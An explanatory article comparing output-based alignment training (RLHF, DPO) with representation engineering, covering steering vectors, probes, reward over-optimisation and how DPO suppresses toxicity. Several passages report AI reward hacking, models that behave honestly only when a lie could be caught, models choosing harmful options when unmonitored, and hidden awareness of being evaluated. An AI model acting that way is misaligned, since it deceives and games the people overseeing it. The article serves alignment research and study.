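# Representation engineering compared with reward-based training on outputs in AI alignment

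## What is the difference between training on outputs and intervening on representations?

A large language model is a neural network that learns from very large collections of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by repeating such predictions. This first stage of training, called pretraining, produces a model that can continue almost any passage but is not reliably helpful, truthful or safe. Alignment means shaping the model's behaviour to fit goals and limits that people have set. Developers do much of this by training on outputs. People or other models judge the text that a model produces, and further training makes the well-judged text more likely. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Representation engineering is a newer approach that works with the numbers a model computes while producing its text. Researchers look for patterns in those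 numbers that correspond to concepts such as honesty or harmfulness, and then read or change the patterns directly.

Training on outputs and intervening on representations overlap more than their names imply, and telling them apart requires some idea of how a model turns a prompt into a reply.

### From text to the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the rest of the computation in terms of the residual stream, a running list of numbers for each token that every layer reads from and adds to.

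A layer has two parts. The attention part lets each token take in information from earlier tokens, with more weight on the relevant ones. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, illustrates this with the word "bank". If "river" stands nearby, attention carries that context over, and the numbers for "bank" come to reflect the waterside sense instead of the financial one. The feed-forward part then processes each position on its own. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the whole step as a sum, with $h_\ell$ for the state of the stream after layer $\ell$:

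$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

The model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for example, has 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 numbers per token, so the states of the stream after each layer come to about 131,000 numbers per token. After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard function turns the scores into probabilities. (The last position is used because only it has access to all of the text so far.) The software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

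Because each component influences the later ones by adding numbers to a shared stream, an outside program can add numbers to it too, and the later layers will process them like any other contribution.

A network's weights are the numbers in its matrices. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every user and prompt. Activations are the numbers the network computes at each layer for each token, and they are recomputed for every input. Outputs are the tokens the network produces at the end.

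A model's written reasoning is part of its output. Many current models write out a long chain of steps before they answer. On one collection of competition mathematics problems, according to Türkoğlu, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 8,793 of these "thinking" tokens. The model generates them in the same way as the answer, and a training signal can score both in the same way, even though the chain can look like a view of the model's internal processes. A method that rewards or polices written reasoning therefore still works on text.

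### Representations, directions and probes

A representation is the pattern of activations by which a model encodes a concept. Many researchers, including Ferrando and colleagues, use "representations" and "activations" interchangeably. The distinction is useful here because the same 4,096 activations can encode several concepts at once, such as a sentence's language, its tone, and whether it asks for something harmful.

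Suppose someone runs a few hundred restaurant reviews through a model, half glowing and half scathing, and records the activations at one middle layer. The average activation for each group is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The arrow from the scathing average to the glowing one, scaled to length one, is a direction for positive sentiment. One can measure how far any activation at that layer lies along this direction, much as one can measure how far north any town lies on a map.

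A probe is a small classifier that measures how far the activations for a new review lie along the direction, and labels the review positive if the result passes a threshold. (In practice, researchers often fit the probe to labelled examples instead of subtracting averages, and a probe can be nonlinear.) Steering moves the activations further along the same direction while the model is running, so that the text it produces is more favourable.

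The idea that concepts correspond to directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists truthfulness, refusal and sentiment among the concepts for which researchers have found such directions. It is less clear how literally to take the hypothesis. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) base their case for steering on the weaker, and seemingly safer, claim that approximately linear structure is common and stable enough for interventions to work.

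A successful probe shows that a concept can be read from a model's activations, but not that the model uses that information. Steering can help check this. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* that if changing the identified activation pattern changes the output as expected, there is more reason to think it is the right pattern. Ostermann and colleagues caution that even this does not fully explain the model's reasoning.

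### RLHF and steering in outline

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes RLHF in three steps. Developers first train the pretrained model on examples of good answers, so that it replies to questions instead of continuing them. People then compare alternative answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which ones they prefer. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring text more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same goal but trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model.

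Lambert shows the effect of RLHF and related training with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with scraps of web text about executive orders and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through such training, gives his name and dates in office, then stops.

The standard example of steering is contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). They ran each of a set of multiple-choice questions through the model twice, once with the answer letter that shows a behaviour and once with the letter that shows its opposite. The steering vector is the average difference between the two sets of activations. When the model later answers new questions, software adds this vector to the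 residual stream at every token after the prompt, with a multiplier that sets the strength and sign. One of their vectors represented sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user thinks. Asked about a plan to eat only dessert at every meal, Llama 2 7B called it a great idea with the vector added and declined to recommend it with the vector subtracted. Steering doesn't change the weights, so the model returns to its original behaviour when the vector is no longer added. In most of their tests, the original model was a chat version of Llama 2 that had already been through RLHF, so the two techniques can be combined.

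### RLHF changes representations too

RLHF and representation engineering both change what happens inside a model. Activations depend on the weights and the input, so training that changes the weights also changes the activations. If a model gives a new answer to an old prompt and only its weights have changed, the computation between the prompt and the answer must have changed too.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured these changes in *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* by silencing a model's components one at a time and recording whether each had been raising or lowering the preferred behaviour's advantage over the alternative. DPO substantially reorganised these effects. It could weaken components that lowered the advantage, although some opposing effects remained. Output-based methods also differ in how they change a model's internal activity. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances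 Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on a model's own newly generated answers raised the intensity and diversity of this activity, while DPO did not do so consistently.

*MetaSteer* (2026) treats DPO as roughly a form of steering that shifts the model's final internal state along a single fixed direction. The analogy is helpful but inexact, because the argument relies on a local linear approximation, and for whole answers the underlying equation is exact only at the token where the preferred and rejected texts first differ.

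Intervening on representations can also amount to changing the weights. Wehner and colleagues note that adding a steering vector in a feed-forward layer is equivalent to adding it to the layer's bias, a constant term that is one of the weights. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) uses this kind of equivalence to build steering edits permanently into a model's weights.

Steering and fine-tuning still differ mechanically. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats every method as adding some change to the activations. A plain steering vector adds the same change for every input, while an altered weight matrix adds the alteration multiplied by the incoming activations, so the change varies with the input. Altering the matrix is much more flexible and involves many more adjustable parameters. For a layer 4,096 numbers wide on both sides, a steering vector has 4,096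 parameters and a full matrix has nearly 17 million. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) likewise concludes that steering and fine-tuning can express different functions, and in its experiments training both jointly did better than training either alone.

### Two questions that sort the methods

The methods are easier to classify by their target, which is the quantity that someone optimises or builds the intervention from, and by what they alter. RLHF and DPO have a target in the text and alter weights. Contrastive steering has a target in the activations and alters activations at run time. Other methods have a target in the text and alter activations, or have a target in the activations and alter weights.

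Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, froze a model's weights and trained only a steering vector. They started the vector at zero and trained it with a loss adapted from DPO, so that adding it at one layer makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. They trained on outputs because contrastive vectors sometimes fail to change what the model writes. In one test, they asked whether to keep a secret gold find or report it, appended the choice to keep the gold, and applied a contrastive "wealth-seeking" vector. The model still advised against keeping it, apparently because the activations at the answer letter did not reliably predict what the model would write next.

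In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) combined the two approaches. They changed the model's weights, but used a training loss computed on its activations. This loss pushes the internal patterns behind harmful text away from their original form.

| | Alters weights | Alters activations at run time |
|---|---|---|
| **Target is the output** | RLHF and DPO | Cao and colleagues' steering vector, trained on preference data |
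| **Target is the representation** | Zou and colleagues' circuit breakers | Panickssery and colleagues' contrastive steering |

Methods that use the same kind of data can belong in different cells of the table. *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering* (2025) starts from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, as DPO does, but extracts a vector from the activations those answers produce, which puts it in the bottom right cell. Methods that use the same form of intervention can also belong in different cells. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) compares refusal vectors obtained by subtracting averages, by next-token prediction and by preference optimisation, all at the same layer of a given model. The first method has a target in the activations, and the other two have targets in the text.

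Some methods combine the two approaches. Zhang and colleagues trained small run-time controllers (256 to 16,384 parameters) with a DPO-style loss, which targets the model's outputs, but they used measurements of the model's internals to choose where to put the controllers.

The obvious comparison, between RLHF and contrastive steering, is hard to interpret because the two are in opposite corners of the table, differing both in what they target and in whether they update the weights. If steering preserved a model's general knowledge better, the reason might be its target, or it might be that adding one vector disturbs the model less than updating billions of weights. Comparing methods within a single row or column isolates the cause better.

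### Standards of comparison

Ostermann and colleagues propose eight criteria for judging ways of adapting a model, including reliability, specificity, data efficiency and reversibility. They also observe that studies of steering have mostly compared it with other steering methods or with prompting, and seldom with fine-tuning (further training of the weights). Direct comparisons with fine-tuning have begun to appear, but most date from 2026 and use open models of up to about 14 billion parameters. Steering also works on larger models. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), for instance, used a preference-trained vector on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. But whether the results of the comparisons hold for models of that size and beyond is mostly untested.

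Three standards matter most for alignment. The first is strength of control, meaning how much a method changes the behaviour it targets, including when someone is trying to defeat it. A common measure is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial harmful requests that a model complies with.

The second standard is side effects, which include any other change in behaviour or ability, such as lost knowledge, garbled text or over-refusal (refusing harmless requests). Figures for control mean little without figures for side effects, because anyone can make a method look powerful by turning up its strength and leaving the side effects out. Xu and colleagues gradually increased the strength of weight edits and steering vectors in two models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters. With every method, the pull towards the target concept rose and then levelled off, while the model's ability to produce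 coherent, on-task text was highest near zero strength and declined from there.

The third is durability, or how far the change survives new inputs, long conversations and further training. This depends partly on whether the method changes the weights or the run-time activations. A steering vector applied at run time works only while someone keeps applying it. Ostermann and colleagues count this reversibility as an advantage, which it is for temporary or experimental changes. It is a weakness in a safety measure for a model that anyone can download, because whoever runs the model can leave the vector out. A change in the weights remains when the model is copied, but later training can undo it, including benign fine-tuning on ordinary data by people who don't intend to.

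## What does training on rewarded outputs change inside a model?

RLHF and DPO have training objectives defined on a model's outputs. These objectives specify how likely each answer should become but not how the network should produce those probabilities, so researchers have to examine the trained models to find out what training changed inside them.

### From comparisons to a reward

To collect comparisons for RLHF, the model usually writes two answers to a prompt $x$ and a person picks the better one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, notes that such comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

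To turn the comparisons into scores, the reward model usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every answer $y$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that people's choices depend on the gap between two scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that scores 2 points higher wins about 88% of the time. The reward model is often a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it so that its scores make people's choices as probable as possible.

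### Reward minus a penalty

Developers then train the language model itself. Write $\pi(y|x)$ for the probability that it gives answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ for the probability under the model they started from. For each prompt, the quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the answers the model writes. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's answers. The weight $\beta$ is the amount of reward needed to offset each unit of divergence. Rafailov and colleagues include the penalty because the reward model is only accurate on text similar to what it has seen, and because the language model can otherwise collapse onto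 a few high-scoring answers.

In practice, a reinforcement learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) approaches the maximum through many small updates. But the ideal solution has a closed form:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The policy $\pi^*$ multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then divides by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. It maximizes the objective because the objective equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \| \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$.

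Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. Answer A starts at probability 0.8 and has reward 0, answer B starts at 0.2 and has reward 2, and $\beta$ is 1. The products are $0.8 \times e^0 = 0.8$ and $0.2 \times e^2 \approx 1.48$, which sum to about 2.28. Dividing by that sum gives A a probability of about 0.35 and B about 0.65.

The penalty keeps the model from always answering B. A model that did so would get an average reward of 2, minus a penalty of $\log(1/0.2) \approx 1.61$. Its total of 0.39 is slightly worse than the 0.40 that the model scores with no training, while the optimum scores about 0.82. The final probability of B depends heavily on $\beta$. It would be about 0.93 with $\beta = 0.5$, but only about 0.40 with $\beta = 2$.

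### The step from RLHF to DPO

The closed form is hard to use directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues avoided computing it by solving the formula for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model only uses the gap between two rewards for the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. Put that gap into the Bradley-Terry formula, replace $\pi^*$ with the model in training, and take the negative logarithm of the probability that the preferred answer $y_w$ beats the rejected answer $y_l$. Averaged over the comparisons, this is the DPO loss:

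$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

In the two-answer example, the log ratio at the optimum is about 1.18 for B and −0.82 for A, so the difference between them is 2, the same as the original gap in reward. If people prefer B in 88% of comparisons, DPO's loss is lowest at the same probabilities, 0.35 for A and 0.65 for B.

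DPO makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones, with larger updates for pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly. It learns from a fixed set of comparisons and doesn't need to generate new answers during training. DPO and RLHF have the same ideal solution if the Bradley-Terry model describes people's preferences, but real training runs can produce different models.

### What the objective leaves open

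Neither the RLHF objective nor the DPO loss has a term for the model's activations. Any two networks that give A a probability of 0.35 and B a probability of 0.65 therefore get the same score, even if they compute those probabilities differently.

Training has a lot of freedom in how it changes the model's internals. Suppose A and B are single tokens, so training has to raise the log-odds of B over A by 2. As *MetaSteer* points out, the gap in log-probability between two tokens is a linear function of the model's final internal state, so this requirement constrains the state along only one direction. If the state has 4,096 dimensions, this comparison leaves the other 4,095 free, though in a real vocabulary the probabilities of all the other tokens add constraints. The earlier layers have even more freedom. Training could strengthen the components that favour B, weaken those that favour A,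 or leave both alone and add a correction in the last layer.

Which of these happens depends on the starting weights and the training algorithm. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, applied six preference-training methods to three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. On a general test of conversation and reasoning, Qwen3-4B scored 7.35 before this training. Five of its six trained versions scored between 7.28 and 7.39, and the sixth scored 5.41. The researchers then fitted linear probes to tell preferred answers from rejected ones by their activations. DPO made the answers harder for the probes to tell apart in the Qwen and Llama models. After PPO, the probes could tell them apart about as well as before. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which reinforces the answers that score above average among several to the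 same prompt, made them easier to tell apart.

This fits the mathematical point but doesn't quite demonstrate it. Models with similar average scores can still write different answers, and Sinha and colleagues did not test whether the changes they found cause any behaviour.

### Two meanings of "reward shaping"

People often use "shaping" loosely for any use of rewards to change behaviour. *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (2026), for example, calls preference training a central mechanism "for shaping the behavior of large language models". In reinforcement learning, however, "reward shaping" is a technical term for adding extra rewards that help a system learn faster, ideally without changing which policy (rule for choosing actions) is best.

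Carelessly chosen extra rewards can change the behaviour a model learns. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point, collecting the reward on each lap.

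Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and for each move from $s$ to $s'$ add

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the factor by which the task discounts later rewards. When $\gamma$ is 1, the extra rewards around any circle sum to zero, because the cyclist comes back to the potential it left. More generally, the change lowers the long-run value of every action available in state $s$ by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the best action stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the original reward, no other change is safe without further assumptions about the task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later extended the result to the full set of reward changes that preserve the best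 policies.

Similarly, Rafailov and colleagues show that in RLHF, adding an amount to the reward that depends only on the prompt does not change the optimal policy. If both rewards in the example rise by 5, the answer probabilities are still 0.35 and 0.65. The KL penalty does change the optimal policy, which without it would always give answer B. The penalty is therefore not reward shaping in the technical sense, although many implementations include it in the reward.

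The learned reward defines which policy is best, rather than leaving the best policy unchanged, so its mistakes become part of the training target.

### Over-optimisation

A reward model is a proxy for what people want. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the regime in which increasing the proxy reward strictly decreases the true reward.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a toy example of how a reward that looks sound can train a model to give a bad answer. Before training, the model gives each of two ordinary answers 49% of the time, and their true quality is 0.9 and 0.6. It gives a third answer 2% of the time, which has a true quality of only 0.4 but gets the highest reward because of a spurious feature. The reward works on the answers the model usually gives, since it ranks the two ordinary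 answers correctly. But the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ is largest for the third answer, and if $\beta$ is small enough, the trained model will give that answer most of the time.

The classic measurement comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at the scale they needed, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its choices, then optimised a language model against the proxies. The gold score first rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the curve

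$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

fitted the gold score under reinforcement learning, with constants $a$ and $b$ that depend on the proxy. Larger proxies led to better gold scores. Surprisingly, a KL penalty did not improve the trade-off. It had the same effect as stopping the run earlier on the same curve, though Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their training settings.

An imperfect reward doesn't always produce a rise and fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that is off by a constant, which does no harm because it still ranks every answer correctly. Gao and colleagues calculate that well-behaved random noise in the proxy would slow the improvement without reversing it. A decline requires errors that favour a kind of answer training can find and produce more of.

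Removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve from Gao and colleagues also describes DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the true reward.

Rewards for open-ended tasks now often come from a language model that grades each answer against a written list of criteria. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on medical questions this way. Every 20 steps, the judge used in training and a stronger judge from another developer graded the model on a separate medical test. Both scores rose at first, but around step 240 the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. In a parallel run on science questions, the stronger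 judge's score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600.

The stronger judge also makes mistakes, so the size of the gap between the judges is weak evidence. The opposite slopes are stronger evidence because a constant bias in either judge could not produce them. The answers also became less varied and more formulaic, as one would expect if the model had learned a format that satisfies generic criteria such as "well-organized". Randomly leaving out about half of the criteria at each step reduced the drop on science questions to 16.4 points.

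In all these cases, a good answer and an answer that merely pleases the judge get the same treatment if they earn the same score. (Sycophancy can gain reward in this way, if raters like being agreed with.)

### Making existing behaviour more common

The closed-form solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows with its reward, so an answer that starts at zero stays there, and a very rare one needs a very high reward to become common. This suggests that training mostly changes how often a model does things it could already do. It is only a tendency, since a language model gives nearly every text some tiny probability.

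In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied changes inside a 1.5-billion-parameter model as it was trained to solve mathematics problems with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained a single autoencoder on activations from the starting model and all the later checkpoints so that each feature corresponded to the same direction throughout.

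The changes were small and gradual and involved roughly ten features, mostly in late layers. Features for arithmetic operators, step breaks and the markup around formulas grew stronger, while features for the content of the problems, such as entities and units, tended to weaken. Much of the improvement was also in presentation. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, while the share correct in any format changed much less.

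Du and colleagues then steered the original model by adding the strengthened features to its activations. The share of correct, properly formatted answers rose to 19.2%, about the same as after reinforcement learning. Overall, they estimate that this kind of steering recovers around 80% of the gain from reinforcement learning. They also collected 29 problems that a related model got wrong before training and right afterwards. When they sampled 64 answers to each problem from the model as it was before training, it solved all 29 at least once.

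After 2,000 further training steps, the share of correct answers in any format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training improved more than the format. The rewards in these experiments were based on whether answers matched known solutions. Lambert treats this kind of training as a separate stage from training on human preferences, so the results are indirect evidence about RLHF.

### How DPO suppresses toxic text

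Preference training for safety usually has to make an existing behaviour less common. The best-known early study of how this works inside a model is *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024). It used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, produce less toxic text.

Their account depends on a closer look at the feed-forward part of a layer. Its output is a sum over thousands of units called neurons:

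$$\text{FF}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i m_i \mathbf{v}_i, \qquad m_i = f(\mathbf{k}_i \cdot \mathbf{x})$$

Each neuron has two weight vectors, a key $\mathbf{k}_i$ and a value $\mathbf{v}_i$. The match between the key and the incoming residual stream $\mathbf{x}$ determines the neuron's activation $m_i$, and the neuron adds $m_i\mathbf{v}_i$ to the stream. Lee and colleagues trained a toxicity probe on about 560,000 labelled comments, then searched for value vectors that point in the same direction as the probe. Many of the vectors they found promote swear words and insults.

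They then ran DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet every set of weights they compared, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its pre-DPO version (1 means the same direction). Many tiny changes in earlier layers had added up to a consistent shift in the residual stream. The shifted stream matched the toxic neurons' key vectors less well, so those neurons activated less. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed the ability to produce toxic text without removing it. To test this, they multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, with almost no effect on how well the model predicted ordinary text.

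In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested how much of DPO's effect comes from reducing the activations of toxic neurons. They studied GPT-2 medium and three newer models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each original model, they set the activations of only the 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity to their post-DPO averages. This reproduced only part of DPO's effect: 24% in GPT-2 medium, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B.

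The rest came from small shifts spread across the feed-forward neurons. Neurons that write in the toxic direction tended to become less active, and those that write in the opposite direction more active. Between 52% and 58% of neurons moved the model away from toxicity and the others moved it towards toxicity, so DPO's effect was the net of two large opposing sums. When Yang and colleagues copied over only the helpful shifts, toxicity fell to about DPO's level or lower in all four models.

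They also designed an edit that used no information from DPO. It changed the activations of 55% of neurons by 1%, up or down depending on how each neuron aligned with a toxicity probe. In Llama-3.1-8B, this lowered the toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.241, the same score as DPO. The model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences overlapped somewhat less with the real text than they did after DPO. So two different internal changes led to the same toxicity score, although they did not produce identical text.

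### What "bypassed, not removed" establishes

In GPT-2 medium, the weights that produce toxic words remained after DPO, and anyone able to edit the model could restore the toxic behaviour by rescaling seven vectors. In the later experiments, reduced activity in toxic neurons explained only a small part of DPO's effect, especially in two of the newer models. Those experiments still support the broader account, that DPO works through many small adjustments and leaves the original mechanisms mostly in place. This would help explain why later fine-tuning can undo safety training.

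Lee and colleagues also present their result as an explanation of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what its safety training was meant to prevent. But they brought toxicity back by editing weights, which doesn't show that a prompt could do the same. Similarly, Yang and colleagues infer from the spread of the shifts that harmful abilities are "thinly masked" and that a small disruption anywhere might release them. The inference is plausible, but it still needs to be tested by disrupting the model at other points and measuring what happens.

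It is also unclear how far the finding generalises. Toxicity in these experiments is largely a matter of word choice, and training might affect other abilities, such as planning a cyberattack, quite differently. Lee and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty, which discourages large departures from the starting model, caused the result, but they didn't compare training with and without it.

Leaving an ability in place is sometimes useful. A model that filters abusive comments, for example, has to represent abuse to recognise it. Run-time steering, like training on outputs, can bypass an ability without removing it, because it leaves the original weights unchanged.

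## Why might representations be the better target?

An objective defined on text doesn't specify which internal mechanism a network should use, and in the toxicity experiments DPO bypassed the old mechanism without removing it. Supporters of representation engineering would rather work on the mechanism itself. They give several reasons, which rest on different assumptions. Some favour changing representations, while others favour only reading them.

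### Where the idea came from

Researchers had located and edited concepts inside neural networks for years before *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) presented this work as a single programme. The paper borrows a contrast from cognitive neuroscience between the Sherringtonian view, which explains thought by the connections between individual neurons, and the Hopfieldian view, which explains it by patterns of activity across whole populations of neurons. Zou and colleagues thought that research on the insides of language models mostly followed the Sherringtonian view, and that this approach had explained simple mechanisms but struggled with complex ones. They proposed to start from representations and ignore the lower-level details.

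The basic method is to design prompts that bring out a concept, record the model's activity, and fit a linear model to the recordings. For a concept such as morality, researchers ask the model to consider how much morality a passage contains, and they record its activity just before it answers. For a process such as lying, they compare prompts that require lying with otherwise similar prompts that do not. They can use the resulting vector both to monitor the model and to control it. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, the approach raised accuracy by 18.1 percentage points without labelled examples, a record at the time.

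Zou and colleagues also valued the lack of labels because a reward model learns from people's judgements and inherits their errors. These errors matter most where the model being trained is more accurate than the people judging it. A method that finds a concept as a direction in the model's own activity could avoid them, but someone still has to decide what that direction stands for. A direction that separates true from false statements might track either what the model represents as true or what it predicts most people believe, and these differ only on questions that people get wrong.

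### Honest models and honest-looking ones

The most important argument for looking inside is that different models can earn the same reward. Suppose that raters can check every answer during training. One model always answers honestly, and another answers honestly only when someone could catch a lie. On the training prompts, both models give every answer the same probability:

$$\pi_{\text{honest}}(y|x) = \pi_{\text{deceptive}}(y|x) \quad \text{for every training prompt } x$$

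The average reward and the KL penalty depend only on these probabilities, so the RLHF objective has the same value for both models. More comparisons or a better reward model would not distinguish them unless the new data included prompts on which they behave differently. Tests of the finished model have the same weakness. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that without a reliable way to detect deception, evaluations cannot be trusted to reveal a model's true dispositions.

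The argument also needs the two models to differ inside. This is plausible, since the deceptive model has to work out whether anyone could catch a lie, and the honest one does not. There is some evidence of such differences in real models. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. Probes trained on the signal could detect the hacking. (Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result.)

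In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from that description alone. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but its output did not mention this. Training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction, but such descriptions can still be false, so it matters that the researchers confirmed these findings with other methods.

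Even so, researchers may look for the internal difference and not find it. Two networks could compute the same things on every prompt researchers try and differ only in a component that stays inactive until a rare cue appears, so a probe would not detect the difference before then.

*Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* gives a more general reply to the usual argument that a sophisticated deceptive model could say whatever people want to hear, but that faking its internal processes would be much harder. Its author used to accept this argument and now rejects it, because people who make it treat the flaws of judging by behaviour as fatal while assuming that interpretability has no equally deep flaws. This seems right, since showing that outputs are insufficient evidence doesn't show that internals are sufficient. The argument supports using internal evidence in addition to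 behaviour, which is a weaker conclusion than many of its supporters have drawn.

### Inputs that training never sampled

Training can only sample a tiny fraction of the prompts a model will receive. If the same internal cause produces a behaviour in many situations, changing that cause should change the behaviour in all of them, including those nobody thought to sample.

*Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* tested an extreme version of this idea. The models it used choose harmful options in fictional scenarios only when the scenario says that nobody is monitoring them. The researchers optimised a steering vector on a single prompt that described good oversight. Adding the vector led the models to choose harmful options on other prompts that described good oversight.

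So a vector optimised on one prompt can work on others. But these models were fine-tuned to switch their behaviour on one cue, so a single internal switch probably controls it, and ordinary behaviours may have more complicated causes. The researchers also optimised the vector to make a particular text more or less likely, so the result is better evidence for intervening on activations than for using them to define the target.

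How well a contrastive steering vector generalises depends on whether the behaviour has a consistent direction in the model's activations. Researchers make these vectors by averaging the differences in activation between positive and negative examples. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that steering worked better when these differences pointed in similar directions, and when the positive and negative activations were further apart.

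The geometry makes the first of these findings unsurprising. If two differences of length one are separated by an angle $\theta$, their average has length $\cos(\theta/2)$, and its cosine similarity with each of them is also $\cos(\theta/2)$. At 20 degrees both values are 0.98, so the average represents both examples well, but at 150 degrees they are 0.26 and it represents neither. Someone who sees only the average, after it has been scaled to length one, cannot tell which case it came from.

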